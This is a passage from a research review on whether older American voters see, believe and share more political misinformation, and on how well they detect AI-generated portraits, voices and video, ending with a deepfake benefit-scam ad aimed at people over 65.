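There can be a large gap between age groups even if most of their members behave almost identically. The gap may only mean that more 70-year-olds than 25-year-olds see or share a lot of political misinformation.

Concentration figures also need careful interpretation. In the health study, the most exposed tenth of participants made more than three-quarters of the visits to low-credibility sites, but only 13% of participants made any visits. Even if those people had all made the same number, the top tenth of the sample would have accounted for 10/13 of the total, or 77%. The table below shows the same calculation for the 2020 networks.

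| What people saw | Share of people who saw any | Most exposed group | That group's actual share of views or visits | Its share if everyone exposed had seen equal amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive networks on Facebook, 2020 | 14.6% | Top 1% | 55% | 7% |
| Deceptive networks on Instagram, 2020 | 1.9% | Top 1% | 96% | 54% |
| Low-credibility health sites, 2023 | 13% | Top 10% | More than 75% | 77% |

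On Facebook, a small group of heavy viewers did dominate, since 55% is far more than 7%. The health figure mostly reflects how few people visited such sites, and doesn't show whether some visitors went far more often than others.

A small group reads most fabricated stories, and its members are probably committed partisans already. An undecided older voter who rarely sees these stories may matter more to an election, and the average gap between age groups provides almost no information about that voter.

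### AI-generated political content since 2024

None of these researchers measured exposure to AI-made video, and as of early December 2026 there appear to be no published trace data on who sees AI-generated political content by age. The available data are mostly about spending. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, keeps a list of ads that campaigns made or enhanced with AI. In early September, its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 such ads. By mid-October, spending on them had reached $137 million, according to its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle.

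The 3,000-fold increase is so large because campaigns spent very little on AI-made ads in 2024, about $62,000 ($187 million divided by 3,000). Some of the growth during the autumn may reflect the Wesleyan group finding ads it had previously missed. The totals also don't separate deceptive ads from harmless ones. More than 70% of the AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

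Spending is a better measure of exposure than a count of files, because campaigns pay to put ads in front of people, but it doesn't show how old those people were. Older Americans watch more television news, so where the money bought television time, people over 65 probably saw more of these ads than younger people did, even if the advertisers weren't targeting any age group. Researchers could test this by combining records of when each ad aired with audience ratings by age.

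Exposure may also be less concentrated on television. People found fake news on Twitter mainly by following accounts that posted it, and they reached dubious health sites by clicking. A television ad reaches everyone watching the channel, including older people who have never visited a fake news site. Only 12 of the 49 deceptive networks of 2020 bought any ads, and ads alone accounted for about half a million of the 37 million Facebook users reached. If AI ads on television spread more evenly, a typical older voter in 2026 may have seen far more synthetic political media than the 2016 and 2020 figures suggest.

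Surveys can't reliably show how often AI ads fool older voters. In an October 2026 Scripps News/Talker Research poll, 43% of voters said that AI ads had fooled them during the campaign, as reported in *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026). That figure covers voters of all ages, and a breakdown by age would be hard to interpret because people can report being fooled only if they have since found out. A low number among the over-65s could mean that AI ads rarely fooled them or that they never learned the truth.

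## Whether older adults are worse at judging political claims, and why they share more

When researchers ask people to judge political headlines, older adults do at least as well as younger ones. Yet older adults share more falsehoods, and in the best-known Facebook study the gap was roughly sevenfold. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), a review of research on how people respond to misinformation, treats the reason as unsettled. Partisanship is the best-supported explanation, but researchers have not yet shown how much of the gap it explains.

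### How well older people judge headlines

The largest body of evidence comes from Sultan and colleagues, who pooled the raw answers from 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements. Participants read news headlines, some with a picture or a named source, and said whether each was true or false. They were right about 68% of the time.

Older participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones (effect of age on discernment +0.38, 95% credible interval 0.29 to 0.47). They were also more inclined to call any headline false (effect of age on response bias −0.19, 95% credible interval −0.24 to −0.14).

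The two numbers are not percentages, but the formulas for d' and c give their combined effect. A rise of 0.38 in d' adds 0.19 to z(H) and subtracts 0.19 from z(F). The extra doubt subtracts 0.19 from both. The changes therefore cancel out for true headlines but lower z(F) by 0.38 for false ones. With these changes, a reader like Anna, who accepts 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, would still accept 70% of the true ones but only about 18% of the false ones. So the older participants were better at rejecting false headlines, and despite their extra suspicion they accepted true ones about as often.

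Lyons and colleagues found no advantage for older people, but no deficit either. In three YouGov surveys around the 2018 midterms, 9,944 Americans rated the accuracy of real headlines on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers measured discernment as a person's average rating of mainstream headlines minus their average rating of false ones. People aged 60 and over rated false headlines 0.16 points lower than under-30s did, but they also rated mainstream headlines 0.16 points lower. They were more sceptical and no more discerning. (Because of a programming error, everyone in the first two surveys read tips on spotting false news before rating anything. Among people in the third survey who saw no tips, there was no detectable age gap either.)

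One team found an advantage and the other did not, possibly because Lyons and colleagues adjusted for political knowledge and interest, which both rise with age. If older people judge headlines better because they know more about politics, that adjustment would hide their advantage.

How participants were recruited may matter more. YouGov selected its respondents to resemble the American population, while many of the experiments in the meta-analysis used MTurk and Lucid, which supply paid participants online. MTurk participants scored 0.60 higher on discernment than Lucid participants, a larger difference than the age effect. If the older people who sign up for such services are unusually capable, selection alone could explain their entire advantage, so concluding that older adults are no worse than younger ones is safer than concluding that they are better.

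Ramos and Van Boven also found that age did not reliably predict discernment. They tested 1,716 Americans and 697 Brazilians around the 2022 elections in both countries, using headlines such as a false report that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump. The Brazilian sample is valuable because American results may not hold in other countries. A meta-analysis of news judgements, *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, found that people in American studies discern better than people elsewhere.

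These results count against the idea that older people have a general bias towards believing what they see, at least for headlines. Lyons and colleagues also considered whether growing up with a few mostly reliable news outlets had made today's over-60s too credulous, but that does not fit well with the low ratings this group gave mainstream news. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) likewise found that trust in fake articles fell with age, although a result about fake articles alone cannot show whether older people are better at spotting them or more suspicious of news in general.

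### Memory and familiarity

Mental decline is the most intuitive explanation for the sharing gap, and Brashier and Schacter (2020) accept part of it in *Aging in an Era of Fake News*. Older adults more often forget where they learned something, yet familiar claims still feel easy to process. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Older people spread more fake news* (2020), adds that this kind of memory peaks in people's 20s and 30s. An older reader could therefore see a false story on a dubious page, forget the page, and later believe the story because it feels familiar.

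If this is right, repetition should raise belief more among older people. Lyons (2023) tested this with 8,730 people from the same 2018 surveys. Each person rated a random half of 16 headlines, then rated all 16 about two weeks later. Having seen a false headline before raised its average rating from 2.04 to 2.09 among people under 30, and from 1.83 to 1.98 among people aged 60 and over.

The prediction held, but the effect is too small to explain much. Even after repetition, the oldest group believed false headlines less than the youngest group believed new ones. Repetition also had only about a third as much effect on the oldest group as a headline favouring their party did. Lyons measured only one earlier viewing, but people may see a viral story many times, which would presumably add to the effect. He also didn't measure memory, so something other than memory could be making older people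 more responsive to repetition.

Brashier and Schacter conclude that cognitive decline cannot fully explain older people's engagement with fake news, because decades of accumulated knowledge help them evaluate claims. Weaker reasoning does not seem to explain it either. Lyons said in the lecture covered by the Harvard Gazette that cognitive reflection, the ability to override an intuitive but wrong answer, rose with age in his data, though it helped older people's discernment much less than younger people's. Ramos and Van Boven found that neither cognitive reflection nor faith in intuition explained their older participants' stronger partisan bias.

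### Digital literacy

Another common explanation is that older people lack digital literacy. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* (Moore and Hancock, 2022) defines this as the ability to analyse and evaluate information found online. Older people have less of it on average, partly because the technology arrived late in their lives. The explanation predicts that they will judge online news worse than younger people and gain more from lessons in judging it. The headline experiments contradict the first prediction, and Lyons and colleagues found no support for the second.

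One reason may be that older people's knowledge of how news is produced makes up for weak digital skills. Lyons told his Harvard audience that digital literacy fell with age in his samples while news literacy rose.

But headline experiments demand less digital skill than Facebook does, because the researcher shows participants a headline and asks whether it is true. On Facebook, readers have to notice unprompted that a post is an advertisement or that a web address imitates a newspaper's. Brashier and Schacter suggest that older people, as relative newcomers to social media, may struggle to spot sponsored content and manipulated images. Overlooking such cues would hurt their judgment, because in the meta-analysis people were better at telling true headlines from false ones when they could see the source (an effect of 0.44).

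The 2018 surveys also did not measure digital literacy, so Lyons and colleagues could not check directly whether people with less of it visited more dubious sites. They concede that digital literacy may still play a role. The evidence shows that older people in these samples could recognise false news, but they may still miss warning signs while scrolling.

### Partisanship

If partisanship drives the gap, older people should favour their own side more strongly in both what they believe and what they share, and the gap should be widest for slanted material. All of these predictions held to some extent.

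In the 2018 surveys, people aged 60 and over were more likely to identify strongly with a party. They also showed more affective polarisation, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. On a 100-point scale, this difference was about 11 points greater for them than for under-30s. The table shows how many points higher readers rated a headline on the four-point accuracy scale when it favoured their party, calculated from Lyons and colleagues' results for the first round of ratings.

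| Type of headline | Gain among under-30s | Gain among people aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| False | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Mainstream | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Hyperpartisan | 0.48 | 0.86 |

For false headlines, the oldest group's extra bias came mostly from greater disbelief of headlines that did not favour their party. They rated these headlines 0.22 points lower than under-30s did, and rated false headlines that favoured their party 0.07 points lower. In the second round, about two weeks later, the oldest group believed false headlines that favoured their party slightly more than under-30s did.

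This bears out Lyons's warning about balanced tests, which Bruns reported: much of older partisans' good score comes from rejecting the other side's stories.

For hyperpartisan headlines, by contrast, older people's extra bias came mainly from greater belief in those that favoured their own party, which people aged 60 and over rated about 0.24 points higher than under-30s did. On average across headlines favouring either party, older people believed hyperpartisan news more than younger people did only in the second round. They were worse at telling it apart from mainstream news in both rounds, but in the first round this was because they rated mainstream news lower, not because they rated hyperpartisan news higher.

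This supports Lyons and colleagues' explanation that older people do well on headline tests partly because the tests usually leave out the slanted stories that older people are drawn to. The explanation fits the 2016 Facebook study less well, because its list of sites also left out hyperpartisan outlets and the age gap was still large.

Only 4,484 of the 9,944 people surveyed in 2018 let the researchers track their browsing. In the tracking period after each survey, between 6% and 10% of them visited a dubious news site. The oldest group was about five percentage points more likely to do so than the youngest. Its members also made about 14 more visits each to mainstream news sites, so part of the difference is a greater interest in news of every kind. But dubious sites also made up a larger share of older people's news visits, which greater interest in news alone does not explain.

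Ramos and Van Boven studied sharing more directly by asking participants how likely they would be to share each headline. In a follow-up experiment, they also asked whether each headline was true. Signal detection theory can be applied to sharing by defining H as the proportion of true stories a person would share and F as the proportion of false ones. Someone who shares every story that flatters their party, true or false, shows no discernment among those stories and applies a very lenient threshold to them.

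Older participants' thresholds for believing and sharing differed more between the two sides' stories than younger participants' did, even after the researchers adjusted for income and education. According to CU Boulder, the results do not show that older people knowingly share falsehoods.

Both teams looked for most of these patterns without making specific predictions beforehand, so their evidence is exploratory. Ramos and Van Boven recorded what people said they would share, not what they posted. Lyons and colleagues recorded website visits but not sharing, and their main models adjusted for party and political interest but not for the strength of partisan feeling. Neither study can show how much smaller the sharing gap would be if 70-year-olds were no more partisan than 25-year-olds.

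### Social motives

People share stories to amuse friends, to keep in touch and to show which side they are on. Brashier and Schacter argue that these goals change late in life. They point to greater trust in others, more difficulty detecting lies and less concern for accuracy when communicating. An older woman might correctly judge a story doubtful and still send it to make her sister laugh.

On this account, older people's sharing should depend less on whether a story is true, even when they judge its truth well. Ramos and Van Boven's results offer little support for this, since age did not reliably reduce discernment in what people said they would share. Lyons said at Harvard that older adults report valuing accuracy, although people may well overstate how much they value it.

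Surveys are poorly suited to studying social motives because respondents' friends and family don't see their answers. If older people's like-minded networks encourage them to share partisan stories, as Lyons argues in his 2026 book, social motives and partisanship are parts of the same explanation. But he and his co-authors could not test the influence of friends or of trust between people in the 2018 data. In *The Misinformation Paradox*, Munyaka, Hargittai and Redmiles interviewed 69 people aged 59 and over and found that they were cynical about the news media but engaged with it anyway. This fits the idea that belief is not what drives sharing, but the study cannot explain an age gap because it had no younger interviewees for comparison.

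A simpler possibility is inattention. The 2025 review notes that people shared fewer falsehoods after becoming aware of how they judged accuracy. Experiments that ask "Is this true?" give participants a prompt they don't get while scrolling. If older people are more easily distracted from that question online, they could still judge claims well in the laboratory. Sultan and colleagues also raise this possibility, but the headline experiments cannot test it because every participant gets the prompt.

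### What reaches older people's feeds

Older people may share more political falsehoods partly because they see more of them. If so, the age gap in sharing should shrink when researchers compare people who have seen similar numbers of falsehoods, as it did on Twitter in 2016.

The Facebook posts available to older adults are also more often political. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) used lists of public pages and groups donated by 1,115 Americans who followed them, and collected posts that a sample of those sources published between 2012 and 2023. Political posts made up about 25% of what was available to people aged 65 and over, compared with 12% for those aged 18 to 24, and the difference persisted throughout the decade. Nearly a third of all political posts came from pages about other subjects, so people can get political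 content even from sources such as a gardening group.

Suppose that people of all ages have equally long feeds and share the same fraction of the political posts they see, and that the same fraction of those posts is false. Someone whose feed contains twice as many political posts would then share twice as many false stories. That is less than the three- or fourfold gap in the lower of the two estimates from Facebook in 2016. The rest would have to come from more time online, a higher proportion of false posts or a greater readiness to share.

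Zaman and colleagues did not measure falsehoods. Their data cover what pages published rather than what Facebook displayed, and do not include posts from friends. They also found that the political content available to people over 55 leaned further right on average, which would matter if most American misinformation favours the right. That result is less certain, because when they counted only clearly partisan posts, they found more right-leaning content among younger people.

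People choose which pages to follow, and keen partisans choose partisan ones, so partisanship affects what appears in their feeds. Adjusting for exposure may therefore remove some of the influence of partisanship. A finding that exposure explains most of the age gap in sharing doesn't show that partisanship is unimportant.

### The oldest voters and the limits of the tests

The reassuring averages may not hold for the very old. *Aging in an "Infodemic"* (Pehlivanoglu, Lighthall and colleagues, 2022) compared 243 people aged 61 to 87 with 265 undergraduates during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read 12 full articles, half of them fake, for at least a minute each. The two groups performed almost identically. On everyday topics, the older group caught 85% of the fake articles and the students 83%. On COVID-19, the figures were 77% and 74%.

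Within the older group, the oldest participants were not uniformly worse at detecting fake articles. Among those who scored low on analytical reasoning, detection of fake COVID-19 articles was poorer at greater ages. Among those in a cheerful mood, the same was true for fake articles on everyday topics. *Fake News Detection in Aging During the Era of Infodemic* (Pehlivanoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a conference abstract on the same research, reports these patterns in people over 70.

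The evidence for a late decline is thin. The researchers added the analysis of exact age at the request of peer reviewers, and the decline appeared only in particular combinations of topic, mood and reasoning, which can happen by chance when researchers test many combinations. This evidence is still the best available reason to doubt that a finding about 65-year-olds applies to 85-year-olds.

Larger studies include too few very old people to settle the question. The average participant in the meta-analysis was 41. If ages followed a bell curve with the spread Sultan and colleagues report, fewer than 2% of participants, or about 200 people, would have been over 75. Their estimate also describes a steady trend across the whole age range, so a rise in discernment between 25 and 65 could produce that estimate even if discernment fell sharply after 80.

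Other findings point to greater vulnerability. Public Health Post reports that older adults had more difficulty judging whether headlines were true in Lyons's study of health misinformation. That may not carry over to politics, where older people have more experience to draw on. However, Sultan and colleagues found that people of all ages discerned political and health headlines about equally well. *Digital divide in information verification among young seniors* cites a study of 6,068 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and France, in which older people were less likely to identify or make corrections of misinformation on social media. This may reflect digital habits more than gullibility, because correcting a friend in public takes confidence and familiarity with the platform as well as good judgement.

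Some voters have dementia, very poor eyesight or no internet connection, but such people hardly appear in any of these studies. The older group in the Florida study went through cognitive screening.

The test material is also much simpler than what voters now encounter. Nearly all of it consists of written headlines or articles, and the main surveys date from 2018, 2020 and 2022, before realistic AI video was widely available. Readers must judge a headline about the Pope endorsing Trump mostly by what they know about popes and elections, and older people know a good deal about both. If they saw a convincing video of the endorsement, they would have to weigh that knowledge against what they had seen.

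## Whether older adults are worse at recognising AI-made faces, voices and video

Older adults judge political headlines at least as well as younger people, but they are worse at recognising AI-made portraits and some computer-generated voices. Researchers have not found a consistent age gap for cloned voices or video, though they have tested few people over 65.

Skill at judging headlines may not help people recognise AI-made faces. Readers can check a headline against what they know, but when they see a stranger's face, they have to notice a flaw in the image or doubt whoever posted it. Years of following politics may help them doubt a source, but don't help them spot visual flaws.

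Political knowledge, as well as perception, can help voters recognise political deepfakes, because the fakes imitate people they know. A New Hampshire Democrat could have found it odd that President Biden was telling his own supporters not to vote, however good the imitation of his voice. Most laboratory studies use strangers' faces and voices, so political knowledge can't help the participants. They test perception well, but may exaggerate how often a politically experienced 70-year-old would fall for a fake of a familiar politician.

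### Synthetic faces

Washburn and colleagues made the most direct comparison of young and old viewers, testing 61 people aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89. Each participant lay in a brain scanner and saw 40 photographs of real people and 40 AI-made faces. Each face appeared for three seconds, and the participant then had three seconds to rate it on an 11-point scale. In the analysis, ratings ran from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real), with 0 meaning undecided.

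| Average rating | Aged 18 to 37 | Aged 60 to 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Real faces | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Synthetic faces | 0.43 | 1.28 |

Both younger and older participants thought the synthetic faces looked more real than the real ones, an effect called hyperrealism, which was much stronger in the older group. In the percentages shown on screen, younger people gave a synthetic face an average 54% chance of being real, and older people gave it 63%. Even the older group's average was closer to undecided (50%) than to certain.

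The two groups rated real faces almost identically, so the older people were not just more trusting overall. This pattern is nearly the reverse of that in the experiments with headlines, where older people's advantage came from rejecting false items.

Older people also saw some difference between the two sets of faces, because otherwise they would have given both about the same average rating. Something about the synthetic faces made them look more real. The researchers' theory that generated faces feel familiar because they are close to average would explain this, but they did not measure how typical or familiar participants found each face.

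Washburn and colleagues predicted that the anterior insula, the front part of a brain region they link to sensing untrustworthiness, would respond less to synthetic faces, especially in older people. Among the 126 participants with usable scans, it did respond less to synthetic faces than to real ones, but the age groups did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the insula may still be less sensitive in older people, because the difference in their ratings was much larger than in younger people's, while the difference in insula response was not. That is possible, but they are explaining why the predicted age difference did not appear, and the age gap in the ratings still has no demonstrated cause in the brain.

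None of the faces belonged to a politician. The researchers also discarded faces with obvious flaws and replaced every background with plain grey, which removed clues that viewers might use elsewhere. The older participants were healthy, had passed a cognitive screening and averaged 17 years of education, so a more typical group might do worse. But people tend to process faces of their own age group more efficiently, and many politicians are over 60, so older viewers might do better with politicians' faces. The researchers note, however, that this expertise could also make a typical-looking fake more convincing.

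The synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, a generator published in 2020. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on portraits from five generators, including StyleGAN2 and the image generator that OpenAI offered with GPT-5. Accuracy depended heavily on the generator, but portraits from newer generators were not always harder to detect.

### Portraits on phones and computers

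Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found a wide age gap in detecting more recent fakes. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 took their online test. Each participant labelled 20 portraits as real or AI, with no time limit. Half were photographs of real people. The other half were made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, which each described real photographs and then recreated them from the descriptions.

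The average score was 85% but varied greatly with age. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the public version of the same data by decade of age.

| Age | Participants | Correct answers | Discernment (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 764 | 88.5% | 2.33 |
| 30s | 534 | 87.7% | 2.27 |
| 40s | 169 | 80.5% | 1.76 |
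| 50s | 121 | 71.8% | 1.24 |
| 60s | 79 | 65.9% | 0.87 |

People in their 60s made about three times as many mistakes as people in their 20s. The oldest group had only 79 participants, but the gap is still very large across its 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 70%.

Response bias was close to zero at every age, so older participants mistook real photographs for AI about as often as they mistook AI portraits for real ones. This counts against the theory that people generally become more inclined to believe what they see as they age. It also differs from the scanner study, in which the older group did worse only on the synthetic faces.

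The two studies differ even more in how well young people did. Younger participants in the scanner rated fakes as slightly more real than photographs, while people in their 20s in the portrait test were right nearly nine times out of ten. Participants in the portrait test first judged four practice pictures and were told whether they were right, and many said that a painting-like look helped them decide. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports average accuracy of 54% with another set of portraits. No single percentage therefore describes how well people recognise AI faces, and comparing age groups within a study is much safer than comparing scores from different studies.

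Accuracy fell more steeply with age among people using phones (about 0.61 percentage points per year of age) than among those using computers (0.23 points). Between the ages of 25 and 65, that amounts to a fall of 24 points on phones and 9 on computers.

Small screens could plausibly cause this, because some of the best clues are small. Among phone users, those who said they had looked at skin or fabric texture scored about four points higher than others, after adjustment for age, sex and the other clues they used. Guo and colleagues found tiny oval and diamond-shaped patterns in the skin of faces from one generator, which are hard to see at normal size but obvious when magnified. Kim and Kim had disabled zooming, so their participants could not enlarge such details.

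But participants chose their own devices, and people in their 60s who use a computer may be more practised with digital images than those who use only a phone. Few older people took the test on a computer, so the smaller decline there is also less certain. Researchers would need to assign devices at random to find out how much of the difference comes from the screen.

Among phone users, men and women also differed, but only at older ages. Women in their 50s scored about 8 points lower than men of the same age, and women in their 60s scored 16 points lower. Women's confidence in their ability to spot AI fell more steeply with age than men's, and Kim and Kim calculate that this accounts for part of the difference. However, they asked about confidence after the test, so low confidence could be a result of poor performance rather than a cause.

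Unfamiliarity with AI explained little of the age gap. Participants reported how often they encountered AI, and among phone users the answers statistically accounted for only about 5% of the relation between age and accuracy. This measure is crude, since someone can see AI images every day without knowing it. Scores begin to fall among participants in their 40s, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to old age. A generational difference in experience with digital images remains possible.

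The test's participants came from online communities and social media, so older people who rarely use the internet probably did not take part. The analysis included nobody over 69. Performance fell steadily up to that age, which gives reason to worry about people in their 70s and 80s but does not show how they would perform.

### Generic voices and cloned voices

Older listeners are worse at recognising at least some computer-generated speech. In *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, Herrmann and Cui (2025) played sentences to 75 people aged 23 to 37 and to an older group of 86 people aged 55 to 79, with an average age of about 61. Half the sentences came from human speakers and half from WaveNet, a Google text-to-speech system. The older group's average d', a measure of how well listeners told the two apart, was one standard deviation lower. If scores in the younger group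 follow a bell curve, the average older listener did worse than about 84% of younger ones.

Most of the older group's extra mistakes were mistaking a computer for a human. The researchers found the same pattern in two smaller experiments, where the age groups did not differ in how often they recognised real human speech. Studies summarised in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* report similar results. In one, older German speakers were less likely than younger ones to detect AI-generated audio, even though nobody in the sample was over 64.

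WaveNet's voices are generic, but imitating a politician requires a clone, a synthetic copy of a particular person's voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested clones made with ElevenLabs, the service used to make the Biden robocall. They cloned the voices of 220 people and asked 300 listeners to label individual clips as real or AI-generated. Listeners correctly labelled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

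The listener's age made no detectable difference to accuracy. If accuracy changes steadily with age, the study's 95% confidence interval is consistent with a fall of at most about three percentage points between the ages of 35 and 65. But participants were 35 on average, and probably only a handful were over 65. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on younger people, and a sharp decline late in life would hardly have affected it.

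Most of the clips were also much shorter than a political message. They averaged about five seconds, compared with 40 seconds for the Biden call, so a voter who heard the whole call had more time to notice something wrong. Listeners did better with longer clips.

Results for faces probably can't fill the gaps in the evidence on voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people on both and found no evidence that those who were good at recognising synthetic faces were also good at recognising cloned voices. The researchers included only people aged 18 to 30, to avoid hearing loss and cognitive ageing. The two skills might be more closely linked among older people if ageing weakens both.

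### Video

Lucas and his co-authors found no age gap for video in 2020, and Washburn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found no consistent gap. The three video studies they list in support date from 2021 to 2023, when fakes were much cruder than they are now. Washburn and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of deepfakes and scientific information by Doss and colleagues, in which older adults had more difficulty.

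The lack of consistent results does not show that age makes no difference. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested current deepfake video on a large number of people over 65.

Video can give viewers more clues that something is fake than a photograph or a voice alone. Barrington and colleagues cite a large study in which people told fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80% of the time, and did worse with only the sound. Viewers who know how a politician usually talks may notice when the manner or the message is wrong, and older voters have had more time to learn how politicians talk.

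Familiarity does not always help people spot deepfakes. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), a laboratory study of 24 people, participants could not reliably tell real videos from fake ones, and they had most trouble with people they recognised. They correctly judged only 23% of the more convincing fakes of familiar people. The sample is too small to show how older voters would react to a deepfake of a well-known senator, but the result is a reason not to assume that recognising the senator would protect them.

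Outside the laboratory, people can also consider where a video came from. In *Through the eyes of seniors*, Huang, Chun and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people aged 55 and over to keep diaries for three weeks about how they identified deepfake videos. Participants looked for flaws in the video and considered its source, whether others endorsed it and whether its content made sense. They combined more of these strategies over time.

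A diary study can't show how often the strategies led to the right answer, and keeping a diary about deepfakes may itself have made people more watchful. But checking a source doesn't require sharp eyesight, so an older person who does badly with isolated faces may do considerably better with a video that comes with a sender's name and a caption, if they think to check.

### Hearing, eyesight and awareness

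High-frequency hearing loss does not seem to explain the age gap in recognising computer voices. Hearing loss usually affects high-pitched sounds first, and computer speech seems to have less detail at those frequencies than human speech. If younger people were relying on that difference, their advantage should have disappeared when Herrmann and Cui removed everything above about 4 kilohertz from some of the recordings, but it remained.

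Ordinary telephone lines also cut off speech somewhat below 4 kilohertz. In this experiment, the filter did not make listeners significantly worse at telling human from computer voices, and it made them slightly less likely to accept the computer voices as human. Poor sound may therefore have helped the Biden robocall less than Wardle suggested, although real calls also have noise and interruptions that the experiment left out.

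The ability to interpret prosody (the rhythm, stress and intonation of speech) explained more of the age gap than hearing did, but a substantial part of the gap remained unexplained. The researchers tested this ability by asking participants to identify the emotion in a speaker's voice, such as anger or sadness. Older people were worse at it, and in both age groups those who did it well were also better at recognising computer voices.

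The experiment provides little evidence about people with serious hearing loss, because the researchers excluded anyone who used a hearing aid and the older group's average hearing was roughly within the normal range. Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *What I See is What I Hear*, showed real and manipulated videos of American politicians and newscasters to 80 people with a wider range of hearing. People with mild to moderate hearing loss spotted 90% of the clips in which only the sound was fake, the same as people with normal hearing. But they accepted only 71% of the authentic clips as real, compared with 89% for people with normal hearing.

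The study was not about age, and only 15 participants had mild to moderate hearing loss without a cochlear implant. Each of them saw two clips in which only the sound was fake, so the 90% figure is based on 30 judgements. The result for authentic clips is somewhat more reliable because it is based on 225 judgements. If that result applies to older voters, poor hearing may make them more likely to dismiss real footage, which would help politicians who falsely call a recording fake.

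There is even less evidence on eyesight. Washburn and colleagues excluded people with uncorrected visual impairments, and Kim and Kim did not examine vision separately from age. The steeper decline on phones could partly reflect poorer eyesight, since many older people find small details harder to see, but this is only indirect evidence.

Awareness might matter more in daily life than in experiments. iProov reported that 39% of over-65s had never heard of deepfakes, but the figure comes from a 2025 press release, and the company benefits when businesses believe that people can't detect fakes. According to the release's headline, as Washburn and colleagues list it, only 0.1% of people can accurately detect deepfakes. Presumably "accurately" means without a single mistake, since the median participant in the portrait test got 90% of the answers right. The awareness figure may be roughly correct,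 but it needs confirmation from an independent survey.

Almost every recognition experiment begins by telling participants that some items are fake. People who have never heard of deepfakes would not get that warning at home, so these experiments can't measure how much easier they are to fool because they don't know deepfakes exist. Barrington and colleagues ran one test without a warning, in which they played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked only whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker's voice, listeners said it was the same person about 80% of the time. The researchers found no significant effect of age here either, but again most listeners were young.

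### Whether the gap will last

The largest well-documented age gap is in recognising AI-made portraits, at 23 percentage points between people in their 20s and people in their 60s. The gap for generic computer voices is also large, at about one standard deviation. Researchers have not established a gap for cloned voices or current video. These gaps will not necessarily grow as the technology improves.

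Older people are at the greatest disadvantage when a fake contains clues that are hard to see or hear. There is no age gap in discernment when a fake is crude enough for everyone to spot, or when it is identical to a real recording and nobody can spot it.

The portrait study supports part of this account. ChatGPT-4o's portraits were harder to detect than Imagen 3's, and accuracy fell more steeply with age for the ChatGPT-4o portraits. Across a 40-year age difference, accuracy among computer users fell by about 25 percentage points for ChatGPT-4o and 4 for Imagen 3. Among phone users, it fell by about 30 points for ChatGPT-4o and 19 for Imagen 3.

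Kim, Kim and colleagues showed the same portraits to 19 AI models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8%, higher than the average for any human age group. The portraits therefore contained clues that many people in their 60s missed.

Voice clones may already be closer than AI-made portraits to fooling everyone. The average results from Barrington and colleagues correspond to a d' of about 0.7, lower than people in their 60s scored on the portraits. Younger listeners who recognise clones this poorly have little advantage to lose as they age. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners could not tell AI voices from human ones even after brief training.

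An age gap can nevertheless persist after younger people can no longer recognise fakes. In the scanner study, the younger group already did slightly worse than guessing, and the older group still found the synthetic faces more convincing. This gap would close only if generated faces became as varied as real ones and no longer looked unusually typical. A difference in response bias could also sustain a gap, because the age group that more readily answers "real" would accept more fakes even if nobody could tell real from fake.

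When a fake has no flaws that people can notice, voters of every age have to judge it by its source and plausibility, and older people seem to judge these well. Better fakes could therefore make everyone easier to deceive but reduce older voters' disadvantage, as long as older voters know that such fakes exist.

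## Documented cases and whether older voters were the target

The clearest evidence of deepfakes aimed at older people comes from scammers who used them to impersonate politicians, rather than from political campaigns. The scammers chose their audience's ages when they bought the ads, and Meta recorded their choices. In other cases the evidence is weaker, such as ads about Medicare or Social Security, or messages sent through media that older people use heavily. In one of the best-known cases, the only evidence of targeting is an accusation by the candidate under attack.

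### Benefit scams on Facebook and Instagram

The Tech Transparency Project's October 2025 investigation, *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*, identified 63 scam advertisers on Facebook and Instagram that had together spent $49 million on more than 150,000 political ads.

One of these advertisers, Relief Eligibility Center, ran a deepfake of President Trump in April and May 2025 in which he seemed to promise "$5,000 per American". The video matched a speech on tariffs that Trump gave in the White House Rose Garden on 2 April, but the transcript of that speech contains no such promise. The ad sent people to a website to claim the money. The advertiser spent $2,500 to $3,000 on the ad and aimed it at people over 65 in more than 20 states, including Texas, Florida and Ohio.

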